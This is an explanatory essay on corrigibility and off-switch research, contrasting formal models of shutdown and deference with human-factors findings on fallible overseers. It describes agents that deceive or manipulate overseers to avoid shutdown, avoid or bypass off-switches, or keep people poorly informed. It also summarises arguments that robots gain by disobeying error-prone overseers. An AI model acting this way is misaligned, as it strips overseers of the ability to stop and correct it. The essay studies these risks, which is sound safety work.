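# Do corrigibility and off-switch proposals assume an unrealistically reliable human overseer?

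## Corrigibility, and what human-factors research studies

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts, and does not resist, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. AI safety researchers do not expect systems to have this property by default. A system that pursues some goal will usually achieve less of it if somebody switches the system off or changes its goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent both. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* and asked whether anyone could build a powerful system without that incentive.

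Human-factors research uses experiments and field studies to examine how people perform when they work with machines. It began decades before AI safety, with studies of pilots, gunners and radar operators. It matters for corrigibility because an AI system that stops on command protects people only if someone gives the command at the right moment and for a good reason.

### An agent that asks before it deletes

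Suppose a small company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to keep a server tidy. The disk is nearly full, and the agent finds a large folder that seems to be unused. Before deleting it, the agent messages an employee with the folder's name, the reason for deleting it, and buttons to approve or refuse, then waits for an answer.

The employee is the overseer, who watches the system and decides whether to stop or correct it. The refuse button is an off-switch, which in this literature can be any way for a person to stop the system, from a physical button to a refused approval. The agent's wait for the overseer's decision is called deference.

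Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for corrigibility, and each applies to the server example. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off, so the agent accepts the refusal as final and does not move the folder to a place that the server empties overnight. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, so it does not describe customer records as temporary files. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken, so it tells someone if the approval messages stop arriving. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems, so any helper program it launches must ask permission too.

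Soares and colleagues analysed several candidate utility functions (numerical scores that the agent maximises) for the simple case of one shutdown button, and found none that met all their requirements. But the requirements on the list apply only to the agent, not to the employee. Suppose the agent satisfies all four. It describes the folder truthfully and waits as long as it has to, and the employee, who has approved thirty such requests since lunch, approves this one as well. The folder held the only copy of last year's contracts, which are now lost even though the agent did nothing incorrigible.

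So there are two questions here, and it pays to keep them apart:

- Will the agent let a person stop it?
- Will the person stop it when it ought to stop?

Oversight needs both an alert employee and an obedient agent, because it fails if the employee approves everything or if the agent deletes refused folders anyway. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the model does not cover whether they were right to press it. That is fair for their purpose, since they treat the button as a small test case for incentives and do not expect anyone to add one to a real agent. But a full solution to their problem would answer only the question about the agent.

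The questions overlap on manipulation. Soares and colleagues fear, among other things, that a capable agent could psychologically manipulate its programmers so that they never press the button. A tired or credulous overseer is easier to manipulate. But the contracts vanished without any manipulation, and human-factors researchers know most about this ordinary kind of failure.

### What the overseer has to do

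The overseer has to be watching the agent to stop it when it ought to stop. The approval message makes this easy for actions that require permission. But if nobody thought to require permission for overwriting files, the agent can overwrite a file instead of deleting it without triggering a message, and only a person who happens to be reading the activity log will notice.

The overseer also has to understand what the agent is doing. Even if the agent gives an accurate folder name and one-line reason, the employee may not know what the folder contains or which other programs depend on it. A ban on deception removes only one of many sources of false beliefs.

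The overseer then has to judge the action correctly, which takes more than understanding it. The employee may know exactly which contracts are in the folder but wrongly believe that the lawyers keep copies. Errors of judgement are measured by the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the overseer lets through, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good actions that the overseer stops. Any overseer can reduce the miss rate to zero by refusing every request, but then the agent is of no use to the company.

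Finally, the overseer has to act in time. The employee can take as long as they need when the agent waits for approval, but if the agent is already running and the employee has only a stop button, the deletion may finish before they have read the first line of the log.

A lapse at any of these points lets the harm through. For example, an overseer who succeeds at each point 95 per cent of the time, given success at the earlier ones, would stop only about 81 per cent of harmful actions. The demands on the overseer also depend on the design of the off-switch. A stop button requires few decisions but constant attention and quick reactions. Approval messages remove the time pressure but require so many decisions that they can lead to approval fatigue, where the overseer scrutinises requests less and less.

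### Human factors and supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who helped to shape human-factors research, traces the field's beginnings to the Second World War. According to Sheridan (2020), *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, factories were producing record numbers of aircraft cockpits, gun sights and radio sets, many of which did not fit their users. Some displays were too hard to read, and some controls were beyond the reach of small operators. Government laboratories recruited psychologists, physiologists and doctors to fix these problems, work nicknamed "knobs and dials engineering". Radar posed a different problem, because an operator could miss a faint echo late in the watch even when the equipment was easy to read. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth took up that problem during the war and so began the systematic study of vigilance, the psychologists' word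 for sustained attention.

Sheridan thinks commercial aviation was probably the first industry to take human factors seriously after the war. The nuclear industry did so suddenly, after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Researchers also found that signal detection theory, a mathematical theory engineers developed for radar and sonar, describes human observers. Its terms include "miss" and "false alarm."

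As computers took over direct control of machinery, the person's job changed from steering to directing, which Sheridan calls supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a situation in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then automatically tries to achieve. The supervisor's six tasks are to plan, teach the machine by giving it commands, monitor its work, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene in an emergency (by taking over or reprogramming), and learn from experience. Sheridan had industrial robots, undersea vehicles and power plants in mind, but the definition also fits the company's file-deleting agent. Sheridan compares the supervisor to a manager directing a human subordinate, and that comparison fits the agent better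 than it fits a welding robot.

Two details of this account matter for AI oversight. First, Sheridan distinguishes the computer that communicates with the person from the computer that does the task, and notes that the two are typically separated in space and time, for example by a narrow channel or a delay. The supervisor therefore sees only what the channel conveys about the work, much as the employee sees the server through a short message. Second, in the last stage of development in Sheridan's history, a single person supervises many automated processes at once.

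Sheridan also offers a precise way to say what "understanding" requires. Sheridan measures knowledge by how far a person's expectations narrow down the possible states of the world. If a folder could hold any of four equally likely things, certainty about one of them counts as log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of knowledge, whether or not the person is right. A second quantity, calibration, measures how well expectations match the truth. An overseer needs both, since someone with very definite but wrong ideas about what a machine is doing has high knowledge in this sense and poor calibration.

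### Four ways in which supervision fails

Researchers have given names to the common failures, and four of them recur throughout the debate about AI oversight.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as they spend more time on watch. An employee who reads an agent's log carefully at nine o'clock but skims it by ten would be an example.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. After fifty harmless requests, the employee stops checking what is in the folders.

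Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to fail to act because the system made none, despite other available evidence. For example, an employee approves a deletion that an agent has marked as safe, although the dates on the screen show that a colleague edited the folder yesterday.

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one operating state but it is in another. For example, the employee thinks the agent is listing files to delete when it is already deleting them.

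The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful, since complacency concerns what the overseer fails to look at and bias concerns how the overseer weighs the machine's advice. Mode confusion arises instead from the machine's flexibility. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that a system with many options requires its supervisor to know more about how it works and to keep track of which mode it is in. A supervisor may misidentify the current mode, or identify it correctly but not understand how the machine behaves in it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists both among the sources of mode problems.

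Vigilance decrement and complacency impair an overseer's monitoring, mode confusion impairs their understanding, and automation bias impairs their judgement. Time pressure worsens all of these problems, and it is central to the best-known argument in the field.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. It is chiefly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist, uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines it more bluntly as a solution that increases the problem, and applies the term to human-factors engineering itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and more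 automation.

Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Bainbridge also counts designers' own errors as a major source of operating problems, though the evidence is thin because people who had collected the figures were reluctant to publish them.

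The operator has to monitor the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced. Stepping in takes manual skill to stabilise the process and diagnostic skill to work out what has failed before deciding whether to shut the process down or try to recover it.

Both kinds of skill fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching the automatic system do this may have become a novice again. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are necessary, so at that moment they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

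Knowledge deteriorates in the same way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same concern applies directly to the server. An employee who managed the files for years before the agent arrived knows which folders matter, but a successor who has only approved requests does not.

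Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from a machine has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. How much this matters depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advises against building the plant.

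Bainbridge argues that monitoring is difficult too. Citing Mackworth's work, she holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare abnormalities, and someone must then notice when the alarm itself stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company's approval message is such an alarm, and the employee has no easy way to spot a dangerous action that fails to trigger it.

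Bainbridge's other reason would hold even for a person who never tired. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator. If its decisions follow rules that a computer can apply faster and with more variables than a person, the person cannot check in real time whether it follows them correctly. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement fell short, it is unclear why the human's verdict should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. An operator can check the details only if the computer uses methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where these are not the most efficient.

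Automation can also hide the failure the operator is looking for. A controller that compensates for a fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer control the fault. On the server, a faulty program might be filling the disk with junk while the agent keeps clearing space. The employee would see enough free space until the agent had nothing harmless left to delete.

The resulting job is, in Bainbridge's words, "very boring but very responsible", and it gives the person no chance to develop or maintain the abilities the responsibility requires. Operators notice this, and at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators switched the process back to manual.

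Most of this is reasoning about industrial plants, supported by a handful of studies, and some steps apply to AI agents better than others. Losing fine manual control matters little to someone who only presses approve or refuse. The half-hour limit concerns a person watching a nearly static display, which is much more like reading an agent's log than answering its messages. Bainbridge also grants in her conclusion that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and an agent that waits for permission lets them work that way. Still, the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work where a person monitors AI agents doing the job, and the steps about knowledge and about checking a better performer do carry over. So does what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene,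 may need the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

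## What the formal models assume about the person at the switch

Bainbridge's operator gets bored, loses skill and falls behind the process. Formal work on corrigibility reduces the overseer to a line or two of mathematics, and this description changes from paper to paper. The differences matter because a proof that an agent will defer usually holds only for the kind of overseer the proof assumes.

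### The press as an event in the agent's world

Soares and colleagues use a three-step model. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and takes a second action. The model represents the programmers only as p(o; a₁), the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a₁. It includes neither their beliefs nor their reasons for pressing the button.

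The paper adapts its requirements for corrigibility to the button by turning them into conditions on the agent's utility function. It adds that the function must not reward causing a press and must otherwise reward the normal task. These conditions also leave open when the programmers ought to press the button.

Much of the paper is about how an agent might try to change the probability of a press. If shutting down earns the agent too low a score, it gains by making a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. If the score is too high, it gains by making a press more likely, and might deliberately do harm to alarm them. Utility indifference, Armstrong's technique, adds a correction to the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses. The agent then won't give up any score, however little, just to change the odds of a press. The proof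 holds whether the programmers press at the right moments, at random or almost never. But it does little to protect the people nearby, because an agent that nobody stops keeps pursuing whatever flawed goal it has.

The overseer's habits still matter because of a gap in the scheme. An indifferent agent scores each action by what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button. Suppose it earns 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected score of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails has an expected score of 10, because every toss without a press is then a head. The paper adds that an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointing outcome, so that the programmers press it. This works only if the overseer reliably reacts to destruction. With an inattentive overseer the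 strategy would fail, but the destruction would go ahead.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the person an even smaller role. It studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A robot that counts these rescues as part of the task has more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

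Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change imposed on the agent's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment. A function I determines from the history whether to interrupt, for example because a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff or an operator sends a signal. During the interruption the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still. A number θ, which starts below 1 and rises towards it, caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every I and every substitute policy, some schedule for θ exists under which it eventually behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible because it rates an action by the best move available afterwards, whatever move the agent then makes. Sarsa, a close relative, is not, because it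 rates an action by the move that actually followed, which may be the imposed one, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" allows for every interruption rule I, including that of an operator who interrupts for no reason or one who has fallen asleep. It states that neither I nor θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, represents the chance that a human presses the button. It also assumes that the designer has already written a correct reward function, so nobody needs the button to fix the agent's goal. If interruptions always took effect, constant interruption could stop the agent from exploring, so during learning some presses do nothing, even when a good operator makes them. In one schedule that the paper proves sufficient, θ at step t is 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still have no effect after a million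 steps. A smaller c lowers that share but slows exploration.

### A person with reasons

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the person into a player. Their other player is a robot, which stands for any AI system. It aims to maximise the person's utility but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, worth U to the person, and it has three moves. It can act at once and bypass the person, it can announce the action and wait for a decision, or it can switch itself off. The person's choice affects the outcome only if the robot waits:

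| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The person knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. Write π(U) for the probability that the person lets through an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

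Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

In an illustrative version of the folder example, the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that the folder on the company's server is junk, in which case deleting it is worth +10, and a 10 per cent chance that it holds the only copy of the contracts, in which case deleting it is worth −40. Deleting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. A rational person, meaning one who allows an action exactly when its value U is at least zero, would allow the deletion if the folder is junk and refuse it if it holds the contracts, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 9. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore 9 − 5 = 4.

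Theorem 1 generalises this. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (here 9) and the expected loss from bad ones (here 4). "The Off-Switch Game" compares this to the theorem that free information never has negative value to a rational decision-maker, because the robot learns the sign of U from the person's decision. The result holds even if the robot is nearly sure the action is good, although the incentive shrinks as its confidence grows.

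The advantage of waiting depends entirely on the link between the person's decision and U. "The Off-Switch Game" shows that if actions are instead approved at random with a fixed probability p, waiting is never better than the best of the other moves. In the folder example, deleting at once is worth 5, but waiting is worth only 2.5 if the employee approves half of all requests without reading them. If the employee approves every request, waiting is also worth exactly 5, so the robot has no reason to prefer asking or not asking.

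A corollary shows that if the robot is certain what U is, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. The paper's summary attributes an agent's incentive to defer to its uncertainty about the person's preferences, together with the assumption that the person chooses well by those preferences.

### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think that assumption always holds. They give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that a responsible car would not offer the child a way to switch it off. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault or respond to it properly.

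To analyse cases between the toddler and the ideal, they introduce a noisily rational overseer, who errs at random and less often the more is at stake. The probability that this person allows an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 0 the person is rational, and as β grows without limit the person comes to flip a coin.

At β = 2 the person wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 38 per cent of the time, an action worth −10 about once in 149 times, and an action worth −40 about once in 485 million. This overseer therefore makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In the folder example, replacing the rational person with this one lowers the robot's incentive to wait only from 4 to about 3.94.

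Raising β does not produce a realistic overseer either. For an overseer to let a −40 disaster through one time in ten, β must be about 18, and at that value the same person refuses 37 per cent of actions worth +10 and decides on actions worth −1 almost by coin toss. No value of β describes an employee who handles routine requests correctly and misses the rare catastrophe, which is the pattern automation complacency would lead us to expect. The formula makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise, but a person can take more care over a high-stakes request only if they notice that the stakes are high. The employee who approved the loss of the contracts did not notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the formula as a very simple kind of suboptimality and say that real human decisions are hard to model.

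Theorem 2 gives the incentive when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because overrides track the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides came at random. At β = 2 and a best guess of μ = 5, waiting is better only if σ is above about 4.5, which means a chance of roughly 13 per cent that the action is harmful. A robot more certain than that does better by acting without asking. If μ is negative, a robot that does not wait switches itself off instead of acting.

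In this model, an unreliable overseer therefore lets some bad actions through and also gives the robot less reason to ask. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot very uncertain. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports lowers the value that the robot produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the exponential formula, which they consider unrealistic in most cases. With only two options, any error comes down to picking the worse one. So they model a fallible person as someone who is rational with some probability and otherwise does the opposite of what serves them. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability p₊ that the action is good, the average values e₊ and e₋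 of good and bad actions, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the person decides correctly about each. With p₋ = 1 − p₊, the value of waiting is

p₊ · r₊ · e₊ + p₋ · (1 − r₋) · e₋

The theorem's printed formula has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, because a loss occurs only when the person allows a bad action. The last line of the proof has the correct term.

This model is better suited to the question of overseer reliability because the miss rate, 1 − r₋, and the false-alarm rate, 1 − r₊, can take any value, however high the stakes. But the person still knows what the action is worth ("by definition", according to the paper) and goes wrong only in acting on that knowledge. The robot also has to know the person's error rates, and the analysis does not explain where those rates come from or what might change them.

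### When the robot does better by disobeying

Both versions of the off-switch game end after one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot an order in each of many rounds. The person is again noisily rational and knows how much each feature of an outcome matters to them. The robot does not know this, but it can infer it from the orders and then decide whether to follow them.

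The paper proves that the best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences, given every order so far, and on average does at least as well as a robot that obeys blindly. It obeys blindly if and only if the person is rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because bad orders are also poor evidence of the person's preferences. Simulations with ten possible actions, ten features and β = 2 as the standard setting show the same pattern.

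The overseer's fallibility is therefore a reason for autonomy here. Milli and colleagues qualify this heavily, because it requires the robot to have a good model of the person. A robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about disobeys too much and can do worse than one that simply obeys, while a robot whose model includes superfluous features errs towards obedience and loses little. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, checks how often its own method would have led it to follow a first order, and keeps obeying permanently unless the answer is close to always.

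The overseer in this model gives many orders, but each depends only on the current situation and the person's fixed preferences, so the thousandth is as careful as the first. The paper acknowledges that people are not noisily rational and calls for work on other models.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person values. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants while working for them. Carey's robot assumes that the person errs less than 1 per cent of the time, and the person is no less reliable than that. The flaw is in the robot's reward function, where there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error has turned a large loss into a large gain.

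The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, each with probability one half. Only the person knows what the risky option is worth. A faulty robot always takes the risky option, whatever the person recommends, because its flipped function makes both outcomes look better than 1. Five per cent of the time the outcome is −50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Nobody can win more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well the person plays. An off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no incentive to comply.

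Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command raises the achievable value to 0.9. The person achieves this by recommending the safe option and then ordering shutdown whenever the robot reaches the point where the button works, so the result depends on someone noticing and pressing the button. The method also fails if the robot can take a route that avoids that point. The faulty robot calculates that a rational person would never stop it there but that a person who occasionally errs might, so it expects to gain by staying away. Even the tiny error rate that Carey assumes for the person is enough to make the robot avoid the button.

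Carey also objects to the ten-order test, because a robot that mistakes two different actions for one can predict every order perfectly, pass, and then perform the worse action indefinitely. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

### An overseer who knows less than the machine

The employee in the server example reads a folder name and a one-line reason, while the agent has read the files. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this difference. The person and the AI each see part of the situation and share a payoff, and the person is perfectly rational given what they can see.

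Their main example is also about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has some code that works on only one of the two, legacy code on 1.0 or modern code on 2.0, and only the AI knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
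|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approves on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is then 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the person still approves only on version 2.0. The four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. This is the best that any pair of strategies can achieve, so a well-meaning AI with a flawless overseer bypasses the off-switch half the time.

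Giving the person more information can reduce their chances to use the off-switch, although an AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0). When the person sees only the first digit, the AI does best by always asking, for a payoff of 1. When the person sees the full version number, always asking yields 7/6, but running one type of code without asking and asking only about the other yields 4/3. The extra information makes the person more useful for some decisions, and the AI does best by asking only about those.

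These optimal plans require the person to know the AI's strategy, and so to realise that a question means modern code. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a person who decides only on their own information and infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked. They think this is closer to real people, citing experiments in which players who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two ahead. Giving such a person better information can lower the pair's payoff, so the AI may have an incentive to keep the person poorly informed.

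Garber and colleagues assume that asking the human carries no penalty. They cite Freedman and Gleave, who show that the main results of the original game also depend on this assumption. None of these games includes a human who is tired from answering many requests.

### An overseer who may not be looking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does treat overseeing as a burden on the person. Its concerns include over-reliance, where people trust an agent more than they should, and decisions that become too many or too complex to check. At each step the agent either plays (acts by itself) or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts or oversees. The person can change the outcome only when the agent asks and the person is overseeing. The model deliberately gives nobody the power to override the agent when it plays, to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible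 and to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by playing instead of asking cannot make the person worse off by doing so. Besides a technical condition on how the two players' interests fit together, it needs the ask-burden assumption, which rules out cases where the person benefits from being asked. That assumption is natural if questions are only a nuisance, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that being asked can benefit the person, since an operator who seldom makes decisions loses the skill and knowledge needed for the next one.

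A second theorem covers the case where the agent and the person share one score, with a penalty for each unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and for overseeing. Among all pairs of strategies that never allow an unsafe action, one has the lowest oversight penalty, and neither side can gain by switching from it to another strategy that keeps the pair safe. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists. If the agent would run into danger by itself, oversight therefore has to work every time it takes place.

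The experiments also use a reliable overseer. In one, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid before lava was placed on its usual route. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated person recognises danger but does not know the way to the goal, so intervening produces a random safe move. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15 per cent to zero, while asking and overseeing each fell from about half of all steps to 28.2 per cent. The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or a payment service, and a language model plays the person. When it oversees a risky step on which the agent has asked, the step always turns out safe. Tests with real people are left to future work.

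The modeled overseer can be absent or not know the best correction, but always recognizes a danger they look at.

### What each model lets the person get wrong

| Model | Random error | Ignorance | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Not defined, since no press is right or wrong | Not represented | Allowed: the programmers may not press |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Any pattern of interruptions, right or wrong | Not represented | Allowed: interruptions may never come |
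| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes, but rarer as the stakes rise | No: the person knows the action's value | No |
| Wängberg and colleagues | Yes, at any rate, with separate rates for good and bad actions | No | No |
| Milli and colleagues | Yes, but rarer as the stakes rise | No: the person knows their own preferences and the situation | No |
| Carey | Yes, in under 1 per cent of choices | No: the error is in the robot's reward function | No |
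| Garber and colleagues | No | Yes, about the situation and, in one version, about what the AI's question implies | No |
| Overman and Bayati | No, once the person is overseeing | Partly: the person sees the danger but may not know the best correction | Yes, by choice, because attention has a cost |

None of the eight models has errors that grow with time on watch or with the machine's past reliability, so vigilance decrement and automation complacency are missing. They could hardly appear in the single-decision games, which have no earlier approvals for the person to grow used to. Orseau and Armstrong allow interruptions to depend on the whole history, so an operator who slowly stops paying attention fits their definition, but they study what the agent learns, not the harm the operator misses. The formula of Wängberg and colleagues could take a higher miss rate for the two-hundredth request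 than for the first, but that rate would have to come from outside the formula.

Overman and Bayati come closest to modelling complacency, because their simulated person learns during training to stop checking where checking brings no benefit. But that person receives a penalty of 50 for every unsafe step and trains for thousands of rounds with hazards that stay in the same squares. An employee who supervises a reliable agent may go months without a bad outcome to learn from, and when one does occur, it may involve a folder that has always been safe.

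## The vigilance condition, and what fails without it

Most of these models contain no rule for the overseer, so an employee who has stopped checking because nothing ever goes wrong breaks no rule. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes one, called vigilance, which requires the overseer to request shutdown whenever the information at hand warrants it. Unlike vigilance in psychology, this condition concerns only which decisions the person makes.

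### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt model a single shutdown request. The agent first makes a decision that may influence the person, such as what to tell them. The person then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not, the agent decides how to respond, and the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. The person receives utility U, where 0 is neutral. The agent's response and the shutdown are separate because an agent that stops may leave helper programs running, and S = 0 only when those have stopped too. The person may behave in any way, whereas analyses of the off-switch game usually assume the person is rational or noisily rational.

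The paper defines three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system is certain to shut down on request. The "do" means that this covers a request in any circumstances, including those in which this particular person would never make one.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. Here I is the information the person has, and U₀ is the utility that would result from shutdown. The person must request shutdown whenever carrying on is worse on average, given that information, and may also request it when it is not necessary.
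- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Caution is needed because vigilance alone leaves a loophole. Suppose the file-deleting agent encrypts the company's server with a key that only it holds. Stopping it would then do more harm than letting it continue, so a vigilant employee would have no duty to stop it.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures, with probability 1, that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. When the person's information favours shutdown, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the outcome is exactly the shutdown outcome. In every other situation, carrying on is at least as good on average as shutting down, by definition. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], where U₀ is the utility under shutdown, and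 caution ensures that E[U₀] ≥ 0.

The guarantee is modest because it concerns an average, so individual disasters can still happen. It also depends on the person being vigilant at the first step, because the agent can't obey a request that the person never makes.

### Who counts as vigilant

Vigilance is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it depends on what the person knows. Suppose that in the folder example (+10 for deleting junk, −40 for deleting the contracts) one request in ten would delete the contracts, and the employee can't tell which. Approving is then worth 5 on average, so an employee who approves every request is perfectly vigilant, even though some approvals destroy the contracts. If the share were 25 per cent, approving would be worth −2.5 on average, and the employee would have to refuse every request to be vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that a person can be vigilant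 with any amount of information by always requesting shutdown. Better information about what the agent will do lets them be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

So an employee can meet the condition while lacking information, as long as they use the information they have well. The averages in the definition come from the agent's actual behavior, not from the employee's impressions. An employee who can see that a folder holds the contracts but wrongly believes that the lawyers keep copies is not vigilant when approving the deletion. Automation bias can therefore directly cause the condition to fail.

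Complacency is harder to classify. Formally, the person's information consists of the variables that feed into their decision, and the modeler chooses those variables. If they include the agent's log, an employee who skims it and misses a warning is not vigilant. If they include only what the employee actually read, the same employee may count as vigilant despite missing everything in the log. A proof that assumes vigilance in this narrower sense gives the company little assurance that its employee will notice warnings.

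The definition also makes vigilance the agent's responsibility, because the agent must "ensure" it. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and the human, which holds only for a particular person and interaction. A company could therefore lose it by moving a tired employee to the approval desk, without changing the agent's code. The agent can help keep the person vigilant by explaining its plans and not deceiving them. It can also satisfy the condition by proposing only worthwhile actions, because even a sleeping employee counts as vigilant if nothing ever needs stopping. But then the company is relying on the agent's judgement rather than the off-switch. The definition even permits the agent to manipulate someone into being vigilant if its other acts do enough good to compensate.

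Earlier methods do not reliably produce vigilance. Utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to change the odds that the shutdown button is pressed, but Carey and Everitt show that it yields a weak form of shutdown instructability only under certain assumptions, including that it leaves the person vigilant. In their counterexample, an operator wants shutdown half the time, and the agent earns extra reward by manipulating the operator, who may then fail to ask for shutdown. An indifferent agent does so and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The operator's average utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

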